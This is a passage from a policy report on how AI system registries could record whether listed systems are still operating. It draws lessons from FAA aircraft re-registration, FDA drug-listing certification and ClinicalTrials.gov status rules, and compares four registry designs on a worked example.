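| Keep the existing system | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every seven years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every five years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every three years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

The FAA chose three years, at a cost of roughly $4 a year per registered aircraft. The error rates for the new options are forecasts by the FAA, which proposed the rule, not later measurements. The FAA also predicted, on a web page about the change, that at least 100,000 aircraft would not be re-registered.

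Aircraft operators and leasing companies objected that one missed form could ground an aircraft or give an insurer a reason to refuse a claim. Some suggested stricter penalties under the old system instead. The FAA replied that it already had those penalties but had lacked a way to deal with owners it could not reach.

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to extend registration to seven years for noncommercial general aviation, which is mostly private flying. The FAA could not distinguish commercial from noncommercial general aviation aircraft, so it extended the period for every aircraft. The change took effect on 23 January 2023, according to the FAA's *Increase the Duration of Aircraft Registration* (2023). The agency forecast in 2010 that renewal every seven years would leave nearly four times as many errors as renewal every three.

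The longer period was attractive partly because it would reduce the registry's workload. A lawyer who chairs an advisory committee at the National Business Aviation Association called the change an excellent solution to the registry's backlog (NBAA, 2023). An AI registry could also develop a backlog if it required more renewals than its staff could process.

### Drug listings that companies must certify

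American drug companies must list their products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and report twice a year any they have stopped selling. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration's National Drug Code Directory* (2006) tested how well this worked. The inspector general, who audits the US health department, compared the FDA's directory with First DataBank, a private database of drugs and prices, and asked companies about random samples of the products that did not match.

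As of February 2005, the directory had 123,856 listings of prescription drugs. The inspector general estimated that 34,257 of them, or about 28%, were for drugs no longer on the market or listed in error. Another 9,187 drugs were on sale but missing from the directory. A further 5,150 were on sale but still in a file of incomplete submissions, where listings had waited an average of 26 months. The FDA thought the inspector general's methods might have exaggerated the problem.

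Old products were being removed from the directory much less reliably than before. In 1991 the inspector general estimated that only 1,400 of about 39,000 listings were inaccurate, so the inaccurate share had risen from roughly 4% to 28%.

For just over half of the outdated listings, the company had taken the drug off the market and never told the FDA. In another 18%, the company had given the product a new code without closing the old one, and in about 13% the company had gone out of business. The FDA had never taken action against a company solely for failing to list a drug or update a listing.

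The rule itself was partly at fault. In a 2021 presentation, the head of the FDA's drug listing branch explained that companies only had to report changes, so the FDA had to treat a listing as active no matter how old it was. Some paper listings were more than 20 years old. According to Loebach's *Drug Listing Inactivations* (2021), many companies listed a drug for a single import or a short contract and never updated the listing.

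FDA's *Requirements for Foreign and Domestic Establishment Registration and Listing for Human Drugs* (2016) closed this gap by requiring companies to update each listing every year or certify that nothing has changed. The FDA considered making companies certify every product separately twice a year, but decided this would be a substantial burden, according to Arent Fox's *FDA Requires Pharma Companies to Certify Drug Listing Info*. Instead, the FDA lets companies cover all their unchanged listings with one yearly statement.

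The first certifications were due by the end of 2017. FDA announced in *Drugs Intended for Human Use That Are Improperly Listed* (2019) that it would mark uncertified listings as inactive and remove them from its public directory. It started with the oldest of these listings in September 2019 and had inactivated more than 50,000 by February 2020.

The FDA thought that listings untouched for more than five years were very likely for drugs no longer sold, but some of the other listings among the 50,000 probably belonged to companies that were still selling the drug and had only missed the deadline. Before inactivating a listing, the FDA therefore checks with the staff who monitor drug shortages and emails the company two or three weeks ahead. A company can usually restore a listing within a day or two by sending a full update.

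According to the 2019 notice, the online directory puts a red "(U)" beside a listing that is active but uncertified to warn readers, and the downloadable version gives the date through which the company has certified the listing.

The yearly statement lets a company certify hundreds of listings at once without looking at any of them. It can also go out of date, if a company certifies a drug in October and the factory that makes it lets its own registration lapse in December. Loebach calls this an unavoidable loophole, and the FDA runs a second round of inactivations each July to catch such cases. The benefits tool could have the same problem if its provider confirmed the entry in October and the laboratory retired the underlying model in December.

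Certification has also helped the FDA decide whom to pursue. In March 2026 it published the names of companies that had apparently failed to report how much of each drug they made in 2024. FDA Law Blog's *Drug Amount Reporting* counted 6,480 companies with inactivated listings and 1,254 with active ones. Many of the 6,480 may have left the business. The 1,254 had recently updated or certified a listing, so officials could start with them when looking for companies that still make drugs.

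### Clinical trials that become "unknown"

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of medical studies, automatically changes a study's status to "unknown" if the study was last listed as active or about to start, its completion date has passed, and nobody has verified its status for two years. *Repurposing of NKA inhibitors (‘cardiac glycosides’)* quotes this definition from the register's glossary as it stood in December 2024.

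*Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022) examined 274,043 trials that started between 2000 and 2020. Between 6.9% and 18.9% of the trials from each starting year had an unknown status in May 2022. The share also varies by field. In *Global trends and gaps in pharmacogenetic clinical trials*, which covers research on how genes affect people's response to drugs, 9.9% of 1,743 trials had an unknown status. In September 2026, the status was unknown for 23.1% of 493 studies of machines that add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, according to *Results Reporting and Registry-Linked Publications Among Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Studies*.

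The "unknown status" label warns readers, but it seldom leads anyone to correct the entry. *Use and reporting of patient-reported outcomes in randomized controlled trials* followed 62 lymphoma trials with this label. Two years later, sponsors had verified only five.

The automatic rule also misses many doubtful entries. On 16 August 2026, the register listed 47,419 trials as recruiting patients. Data Lookout's *The One-Word Test for Abandoned Clinical Trials* (2026) found that 13,517 of them, or 28.5%, had passed their primary completion date, the day researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main question. Nobody had edited the records of 12,403 of these trials since that date. Data Lookout sells a service for monitoring trials, so it benefits from finding faults in the register, but it explains its method and anyone can repeat the count.

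One of these records, for a breast cancer trial, still lists the trial as "recruiting" and has not been edited since June 2014, although its primary completion date passed in 2018. The register probably hasn't marked it "unknown" because the automatic rule uses the study's final completion date, which can be later. If the sponsor entered a distant final date, the rule would not apply until then.

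An older version of the rule, in an archived *Glossary Definition* from 2013, did not have this gap. It applied the "unknown" label to any open or active study whose status nobody had confirmed for two years, whatever its completion date. About 7% of the trials listed as recruiting in August 2026, or roughly 3,400, had gone more than two years without an update. Most of them would probably have become "unknown" under the older wording. An AI registry should base its "unknown" label only on the date of the last confirmation, so that an operator cannot postpone the label by predicting that a project will run for years.

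### How often to ask

A simple model can estimate how many dead entries a register would contain with different intervals between confirmations. Suppose that operators confirm 1,000 entries as active on 1 January and that systems retire at a constant rate *r* per year. After *t* years, the share still running is e^(−rt), so the share of listed entries that are dead is 1 − e^(−rt). If nobody corrects an entry until the next confirmation, *T* years after the last, the average share of dead entries over the interval is:

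1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The Department of Veterans Affairs retired 72 of the 227 uses of AI it had listed a year earlier, or about 32%, which corresponds to *r* = 0.38. At that rate, 316 of the 1,000 entries would describe retired systems by the end of the year, and the average number over the year would be 168, or about 17%.

That rate may be too high for working systems, because it includes projects that the department abandoned before launch. Das and colleagues matched 584 deployed uses across the federal inventories. A year later, agencies had retired 80 of them, or about 14%, which corresponds to *r* = 0.15. The table gives results for both rates.

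| Confirmation | Dead entries if 32% retire each year | Dead entries if 14% retire each year |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 9% | 4% |
| Every year | 17% | 7% |
| Every two years | 30% | 14% |
| Never | 85% after five years | 53% after five years |

The first three rows are averages over the interval. The last row covers a single group of entries over five years, so a register that kept adding new systems would have a lower share of dead entries overall.

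The model also assumes that old and new systems retire at the same rate and that every operator answers on time and truthfully. False answers would make the figures worse, because a dead entry that someone confirmed without checking would stay in the registry until at least the next round.

Operators who report a closure straight away improve the figures. If half of them did so and the others waited for the next confirmation, the average at the higher rate would fall from 17% to about 9% with yearly confirmation, and from 30% to about 19% with confirmation every two years.

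The FAA's forecasts suggest that a real register could become inaccurate faster than this model predicts. If retirements alone produced the FAA's 5.7% error rate with renewal every three years, the model would predict about 13% with renewal every seven, but the FAA forecast 21.7%. The FAA's figure also includes other errors, such as old addresses.

### Making something depend on the entry

Companies have a stronger reason to keep an entry current if they lose something when it lapses. When the FDA inactivates a drug listing, it sends the inactivation date to a data file that affects payments by the government's health insurance programmes. *Data Inactivation*, an FDA presentation by Arora, lists reimbursement problems among the consequences for a company. The law firm Arent Fox warns that private insurers may also stop paying.

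Before this, the incentive was weaker. Loebach describes companies that paid little attention to their listings as long as imports and insurance payments for their current products continued. The inspector general suggested that Congress make a drug's listing a condition of payment by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to FDAnews' *HHS OIG Faults FDA for Incomplete National Drug Code Directory*.

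The benefit has to depend on keeping an entry current, not just on creating it. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish the results. Gresham and colleagues trace the first jump in registrations to that year. But the journals' condition concerned registration at the start of a trial, so it gave researchers much less reason to update an entry than to create one. It probably did more to get trials registered than to keep their entries current.

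For the benefits tool, the city's finance office could withhold the software company's yearly fee until the welfare office had confirmed the tool's registry entry. A late confirmation would then delay the company's payment without affecting anyone's housing benefit. If the city stopped paying the fee, the finance office would also have a reason to ask whether the tool was still running.

This would not work for free software or tools that a city's staff built themselves. It could also encourage careless confirmations, since the software company would press the welfare office to complete the form quickly.

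### Comparing entries with independent data

Cross-checks can find errors that no operator has reported. The inspector general found one company with 1,932 products in First DataBank, where listing was voluntary, and none in the FDA's directory, where it was compulsory. First DataBank's staff said they pursued companies for updates. The FDA's staff did not look for unlisted drugs, and from 2001 to 2005 they also stopped telling companies when a submission was incomplete.

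Payment records are another independent source. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Approval Status of Drugs Paid for by Medicaid* compared the directory with the drugs Medicaid paid for in 2008. Only 62% of those drugs had an approved application number in the directory.

A mismatch between two records shows that something needs checking, but not which record is wrong. In *Prevalence of clinical trial status discrepancies*, Fleminger and Goldacre (2018) compared 10,492 trials listed on both ClinicalTrials.gov and the European Union's register. For 16.2% of them, the registers disagreed about whether the trial had finished. About nine tenths of these trials were marked complete on the American register but not on the European one. Most of those European entries were probably out of date, though a researcher would have to contact the sponsors to be sure.

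The drug audit shows why this follow-up matters. The FDA's directory had 94,682 listings with no match in First DataBank. The inspector general investigated a random sample of 200 and found that only 36% were discontinued or listed in error, so deleting every unmatched listing would have been wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

Suppliers hold the best independent data on AI systems. A software company knows which cities pay for its benefits tool, and an AI laboratory knows which customers still send requests to its model. A regulator could compare suppliers' customer lists with deployers' entries to find missing entries and entries for systems no longer in use. Suppliers would object to handing over their customer lists, so the regulator would need to keep them confidential. The comparison would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

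### Keeping a dated history

An official who overwrites an entry erases the old information and the evidence of how long it was wrong. ClinicalTrials.gov avoids this by keeping every version of every record. Data Lookout compared records day by day from late March to early August 2026 and found 6,444 changes to completion dates, of which 74% moved the date later. The current version of a trial's record alone would not show whether its date had ever moved.

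Old versions of an entry also have to be easy to find. ClinicalTrials.gov puts them behind a separate tab, and Data Lookout once wrongly claimed that the register discarded them.

Closing an entry automatically can also leave the wrong end date on record. Some drug companies told the FDA that they would let the listings of discontinued products lapse. The FDA objected because the inactivation date would then differ from the date the company stopped selling the drug, which could cause trouble for pharmacies and insurers. Companies must report the true end date even after an inactivation.

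An AI registry should record when a change happened separately from when someone reported it. Suppose a welfare office switched off a benefits tool on 12 June 2026 but did not tell the registry until 3 September. If an official checked a claimant's application in July, the claimant needs the June date to know that the tool was not used. The registry's keeper needs both dates to measure how quickly the office reports changes, in this case 83 days.

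Storing old versions takes operators almost no work, since the registry's software can do it. But the public history may need some limits. If an entry once included a named official's telephone number, there is little reason to publish that number forever.

### What an AI registry could adopt

Periodic confirmation is the easiest of these rules to adopt. Software can send the reminders and mark late entries "unknown", so the main burden is staff time. If an official needed 15 minutes to check each of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 US federal inventory, a yearly confirmation would take about 900 hours across the government. Confirming twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues proposed for frontier models, would double that, though the extra work would be trivial for a register of a few dozen models.

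A single statement covering every entry, like the one the FDA accepts, would take less work but be less reliable. A reasonable compromise would be to let an organisation confirm its address and other stable facts at once, but require it to report separately whether each system is still running.

A rule that ends the right to operate when a registration expires is a poor fit for many AI systems. An aircraft can stay on the ground while its owner completes a form, but switching off a tool because of late paperwork could delay decisions about people's housing. It would be safer to let the tool's registered status expire but leave the tool running while the registry keeper contacts the office using it. If the office still did not reply, the regulator could fine it or order an inspection.

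The AI Act requires people to keep their registry entries up to date but never requires them to confirm that they have. The EU's Medical Device Regulation does have a confirmation rule. Under Article 31, manufacturers and importers must confirm their registration details within a year of registering and every two years after that. National authorities can act against a company that is more than six months late. The rule covers the company's details, not whether each device is still on sale, but it shows that EU product rules can include such a duty.

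Choosing the right interval is harder because AI registers collect little of the evidence needed. The US inventory lacks retirement dates, so researchers have to estimate retirement rates from changes between editions, and they cannot tell how many agencies report retirements promptly. A registry that recorded when each system was retired, when that was reported and how many operators missed a deadline could calculate these figures after a few rounds. It could then ask operators more often about kinds of system that are retired quickly and less often about those that run for years.

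Even that would not reveal how many confirmations are false. To find out, the keeper would need to inspect a random sample of entries, as the inspector general did with drugs. A sample of 200 can estimate the share of dead entries in a large register to within about seven percentage points. Inspectors would have to see logs or visit the office, which takes much longer than filling in a form, but only the organisations in the sample would have to spend that time.

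## The arguments for and against recording operational status

The case for adding a status field to a registry rests on four premises:

1. People who use a registry need to know which systems can affect people now.
2. They can't work this out from the other fields.
3. Some identifiable party knows the answer and can report it cheaply.
4. An imperfect status field misleads people less than having none.

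The first three hold up fairly well with some rewording. The fourth depends on how the field works and how much people trust it.

### Premise 1: Users need to know which systems can affect people now

A registry that mixes live systems with plans and abandoned trials, without saying which is which, wastes its users' time. Someone whose housing benefit has just stopped wants to know whether software scored the claim, and a regulator with ten inspectors wants to send them to systems that are running. Das and Guha found that, among records that gave a life-cycle stage, only 49.5% described systems in operation, while 26.9% described systems in development, 16.6% pilots and 6.5% retired systems. Even if every pilot was handling real cases, about a third of these systems could not have been affecting anyone.

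The main objection is that retired systems can still affect people. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used Hurricane Score to estimate how likely people in a monitoring programme were to abscond. According to Lawfare, the score relied partly on demographic information, including characteristics that raise significant equal protection concerns. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, retired the tool in July 2026, but someone it scored in 2025 could still be living under conditions that officials set with its help. A retired model can also do harm if someone steals its stored weights.

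Labeling a system "retired" might encourage people to stop looking at it, or officials to delete its entry. Retired systems may already get less attention. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 63% of the department's 2024 entries, mostly for new or retired projects, had no label for their use of personal data.

This is a good reason to keep retired entries complete, but it doesn't count against recording status. Das and colleagues recommend keeping these entries visible and showing when each system was operating. Someone appealing against an old decision needs this information.

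Old entries can also be evidence for someone challenging an old score. In 2024 the department reported an established process for contesting an outcome that involved Hurricane Score. In 2025 it reported that the law did not allow an appeal, and it did not explain the change.

The premise is therefore better worded as a need to know *when* a system could affect people, including whether it can now.

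### Premise 2: The other fields don't give the answer

A start date does not show whether a system has stopped, and a recent edit may only have corrected a telephone number. A system's presence in a register does not necessarily mean it is in use either. Das and Guha found that 91% of the Dutch register's records described systems in operation, while 65.5% of Colombia's described systems in development.

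A registry could do without a status field by listing only live systems and removing each one when it closes, but readers may not know why an entry has gone. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, noticed that Amsterdam had removed two entries from its register between January and August 2021. One described a system for monitoring whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Its page was still on the website but no longer on the homepage, and they could not tell why it had been removed. The city might have stopped using the system or only stopped advertising it. An end date and a short reason would have made clear which.

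A list of only live systems would also leave out systems that people might still want to influence. In their survey of 34 European registers, which Peljto and colleagues review, Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana recommend including decommissioned systems as well as those in development, so that citizens can take part early. A register that follows this advice needs a status field to show which systems are in development, live or decommissioned.

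A more serious objection is that a regulator would learn more from evidence of use, such as an AI laboratory's records of customers' requests, than from an operator's declaration. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes other ways to identify which model is in use. Developers can train a model to give its name and version when asked, or embed a hidden pattern, called a watermark, in its weights. Researchers are also developing tests for whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of another.

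These methods mostly help someone who has already found a system and can question it or examine its files. They would not reveal a benefits tool that only a welfare office's staff can open. Usage records reveal more, but they show only that a customer is sending requests, not whether anyone's benefit depends on the replies. Tracking also raises privacy concerns, as the report acknowledges.

Such evidence is therefore more useful as a check on operators' declarations than as a replacement for them.

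### Premise 3: Someone knows the answer and can report it cheaply

A welfare office knows whether its staff use a benefits tool, and the software company knows whether it still sells the tool. Either could report the end of use or sale by entering a date. EU legislators evidently did not find reporting status too burdensome, since they kept the status item when they shortened the form for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk.

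However, a registry has to make someone responsible for reporting operational status, because people who know it may not report it even when doing so is easy. Satellite operators usually know when a satellite has failed, but few governments pass this on to the United Nations, which only recommends that they do so.

Operational status is harder to record for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see who is running the copies. A developer can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar models hosted by companies, or modified versions shared publicly. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), these signs can reveal kinds of misuse but do not make up for the lack of visibility. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that such models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, in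 several countries. A company at the end of that chain may not know which model its product started from.

A regulator would have particular reason to look for systems built on open-weight models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these systems inherit the original model's flaws, and its developer cannot guarantee that those who build on it will install a fix.

No single party can report whether every copy of an open-weight model is running, but a registry can still record the status of deployments whose operators are known. For example, a city that runs a benefits tool on its own server can report on that copy. The registry should state that it does not cover operators who stay hidden, instead of asking the developer to guess.

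The other objection is that every new duty burdens small firms most. A large laboratory can spread the work of learning the rules over many products, while a five-person company has to learn the same rules for one. McKernon and colleagues warn against overburdening small organisations and would leave out any information that a registry cannot clearly link to its purposes. Operational status meets that standard if one purpose is to identify the systems that inspectors should visit. The registry could reduce the work by emailing each operator its current entry with a link for corrections.

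McKernon and colleagues also mention that developers want to avoid further regulation, a motive that a shorter form would not remove. A company that expects inspections if it reports a system as "in operation" has a reason to answer late or falsely.

### Premise 4: An imperfect status field misleads less than none

When an entry gives no status, many readers will probably assume that the system is running. A dated status gives them better evidence, and they can trust "in operation, confirmed last month" more than the same words dated 2022. A regulator who doesn't trust the status field at all can ignore it and treat every entry as live, as they would have to without the field, so on this view the field does harm only when people trust it too much.

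Many people would probably accept a "retired" label without checking whether the system was still running, whereas an empty field might prompt them to ask. If a welfare office listed a forgotten agent as retired, few people would check whether it was still writing to employers.

A label that shows a system as not yet running can mislead in the same way. FedScoop reports that in 2026 ICE changed the public inventory status of a translation tool used in immigration interviews from pre-deployment to deployed, and gave its start date as June 2025. By then the tool had been operating for about a year. Someone preparing for an interview could have concluded from the earlier entry that ICE was not using the tool yet.

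A false label can also save an operator work. In the 2025 US inventory, operators did not have to answer questions about staff training, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses listed as "pre-deployment" or "retired". Nothing suggests that ICE chose its label for this reason, but an operator could avoid the questions by listing a tool as retired while still using it.

A registry can make this less attractive. Duties that arose while a system was running should survive its closure, so an agency that owed an impact assessment in May still owes it after retiring the system in June. The operator should also have to report the last day of use and how it cut off access, because an inspector can check both. Das and colleagues want agencies that move a use into or out of a high-impact category to explain whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. Operators could answer the same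 question when they retire a system.

A registry should require more evidence for "retired" than for "in operation" because wrongly listing a system as retired can do more harm. People may remain exposed to a running system that nobody is checking, whereas listing a retired system as running leads at most to an unnecessary phone call from a regulator.

Even so, the premise isn't true as worded, because a status label on its own can mislead people more than a blank. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a dated status that expires unless someone confirms it is better than none, provided that people don't treat it as proof.

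### Commercial plans and security

A status field could reveal things that companies and agencies have reason to hide. Competitors can learn about a company's next product from a planned retirement date. If a dozen deployers of one supplier's system close their entries in a month, rivals can see that the supplier is losing customers. Fraudsters could learn when a tax office's detection system is switched off. Attackers could search for tools that the provider has withdrawn but a deployer still runs, and so find software that nobody is repairing.

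Delayed publication deals with most of the commercial problem. A company could give the registry a planned retirement date in confidence, and the registry could publish it once the company had told its customers. Large AI developers already publish retirement dates for many of their models. Hiding the loss of a customer is harder to justify, because people affected by a deployer's decisions need to know when it stopped using the tool. Their interest should usually outweigh the supplier's embarrassment.

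Delaying publication works less well when the concern is security. If the registry published a fraud detector's status six months late, a claimant might not learn about the system until after the deadline for an appeal. Publishing less detail would be better. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch consumer and markets authority, ACM, describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because full disclosure could undermine its supervision of companies. A tax office could publish that it used a fraud detector during 2026 without listing the weeks when it was down. If a tool no longer has a supplier, the registry could show this only to the regulator and the deployer until the deployer replaces the tool.

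When a registry withholds a system's status, it should mark the entry "withheld." Das and colleagues want public files to distinguish answers that are secret by law from those an agency left blank. Readers who see that an answer was withheld can ask an oversight body to look into it, whereas they would likely take an unexplained gap for neglect.

### Do registers reassure people without holding anyone to account?

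Cath and Jansen wrote *Dutch Comfort* in reply to *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi's defence of the first city registers, in Amsterdam and Helsinki. The two registers then had eight entries between them. The entries covered ordinary matters such as parking and maintenance reports, and Floridi liked this because it presented AI as a normal public utility. The registers also gave residents a way to send feedback, and he expected that other cities could copy them.

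His boldest claim was that a register improves decisions about what a city should do with AI even if nobody reads it, because someone may be watching. But he accepted that openness might not be enough to create trust. He wanted feedback to have real consequences and the public to help plan AI services from an early stage.

Cath and Jansen, who had done doctoral fieldwork in the Netherlands, thought this much too optimistic. The registers left out the most harmful uses, and even their entries on harmless-looking subjects were incomplete. Amsterdam's entry on parking control did not cover the scanning vehicles that companies operated in the city, and its entry on crowd monitoring did not mention that the police were testing facial recognition in the same places. They compared the registers to security theatre, visible precautions that make people feel safer but protect them little or not at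 all, and called the AI equivalent "ethics theater".

Cath and Jansen also pointed out that people were already scrutinizing governments' automated systems. Before Amsterdam had a register, campaigners had won a court case against a system for detecting welfare fraud, although the government had disclosed little about how it worked. They doubted that a register would give such critics enough information to hold anyone to account. And because cities registered systems that they had already decided to use, the registers bypassed the question of whether to use AI at all. Cath and Jansen still called the registers a laudable first step, which could help if governments also set limits on the use of AI and standards of accountability.

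Later research supports parts of both arguments. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) drew on interviews with 27 people and on 33 policy documents. It found that public bodies disclosed selectively and that the oversight authorities and watchdog groups did not find the registers useful, much as Cath and Jansen had feared. It also found that civil servants reflected on their systems as they registered them. The possible disciplining effect on officials did not depend on a large readership, which fits Floridi's claim.

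A Dutch interior ministry official told NL Digital Government that giving people insight into algorithms makes public bodies more accountable, but Nieuwenhuizen's interviews offer little support for this.

One problem is that designers have not decided who should read a register. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. *The map is not the territory* (2025) suggests using that register to direct different readers to information held elsewhere, so that each entry would not need to be complete. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), some critics would rather design registers for oversight bodies and watchdog groups, which are better able to use the information.

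These views imply different requirements for a status field. If Floridi is right, the field has some value even if nobody reads it, because an official who has to declare that a tool is off may go and check. That effect would fade if the official had to declare the status only once.

Cath and Jansen's criticism suggests that a "retired" label could create an appearance of accountability without remedying any harm. If a city announced that it had retired a discredited fraud detector, the public might consider the matter closed even though nobody had compensated the people wrongly accused. The entry should therefore continue to show how to appeal after the tool is retired. A status field also cannot help with a system that the city never registered.

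A watchdog group would learn more from a downloadable history of every status change than from the current label alone. If a register serves as a gateway to further information, it should list, alongside the status, the office that holds the logs and can confirm it.

### Four designs compared on one search

Suppose researchers find a fault in an AI laboratory's model, and a regulator wants to find every live system built on it. The numbers here are invented. The register has 100 entries that name the model, 60 for live systems and 40 for systems that have closed. Another 10 live systems use the model but have no entry, so the regulator has 70 to find.

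In a register with a single undated label, the entries look like this:

| | Label: in operation | Label: retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually live | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Actually closed | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The four live systems with a "retired" label might include a forgotten agent and a tool whose operator wanted to escape its duties.

With a dated label, operators must confirm every year that a system labelled "in operation" is still running. Of the 15 operators with outdated labels, seven correct them when reminded, two confirm them without checking, and six don't reply. Six operators of live systems also miss the deadline, so 12 entries lapse to "unknown". The regulator contacts every operator whose system is labelled "in operation" or "unknown".

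For the last design, the regulator also has the laboratory's records of which customers still send requests to the model. With these, it finds three of the four live systems marked "retired" and six of the ten with no entry. The other five run on downloaded copies, so they don't appear in the records. It can also cross off six closed systems, but the records lead it to three customers who are only testing the model.

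| Design | Contacted | Live systems found | Live systems missed | Chased in vain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No status | 100 | 60 | 10 with no entry | 40 closed systems |
| Undated label | 71 | 56 | 14: 10 with no entry, 4 labelled "retired" | 15 closed systems labelled "in operation" |
| Dated label that lapses | 64 | 56 | 14: the same ones | 8 closed systems: 6 "unknown", 2 wrongly confirmed |
| Dated label checked against usage records | 70 | 65 | 5 on downloaded copies: 4 with no entry, 1 labelled "retired" | 5: 2 closed systems, 3 customers testing the model |

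Without independent data, the regulator misses the fewest live systems when the register records no status, because it has to contact everyone. The undated label spares the regulator 25 useless enquiries but leads it to miss four live systems, which would not be justified for a serious fault.

The regulator can avoid it by using status to decide whom to contact first, not whom to leave out. With the dated label, 50 of the 52 entries labelled "in operation" are live systems. Six more live systems are among the 12 "unknown" entries, and the last four are among the 36 "retired" entries. A regulator without a status field who contacted 52 entries at random would find only about 31 live systems. If the fault is hurting people, reaching 50 live systems in the first round is a large benefit. Whether to go on to the "retired" entries, at nine enquiries for each live system found, depends on how serious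 the fault is.

The expiry rule nearly halves the wasted enquiries but finds no additional systems, because in this example nobody has to reconfirm a retirement. Asking operators to reconfirm once, perhaps a year later, could catch an honest mistake such as the forgotten agent, though it would not stop a deliberate lie. The regulator must also treat "unknown" as possibly live, because it would miss six more systems if it skipped those 12 entries.

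The regulator can find systems with no registry entry only through the usage records, and how well this works depends on who runs the model. If customers reach it through a reseller such as Amazon, the regulator needs the reseller's records too. If every system ran on a downloaded copy, the laboratory's records would add nothing, and the regulator would again miss 14 systems and pursue eight without result.

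All four searches also depend on entries that name the underlying model, which the EU database does not require.
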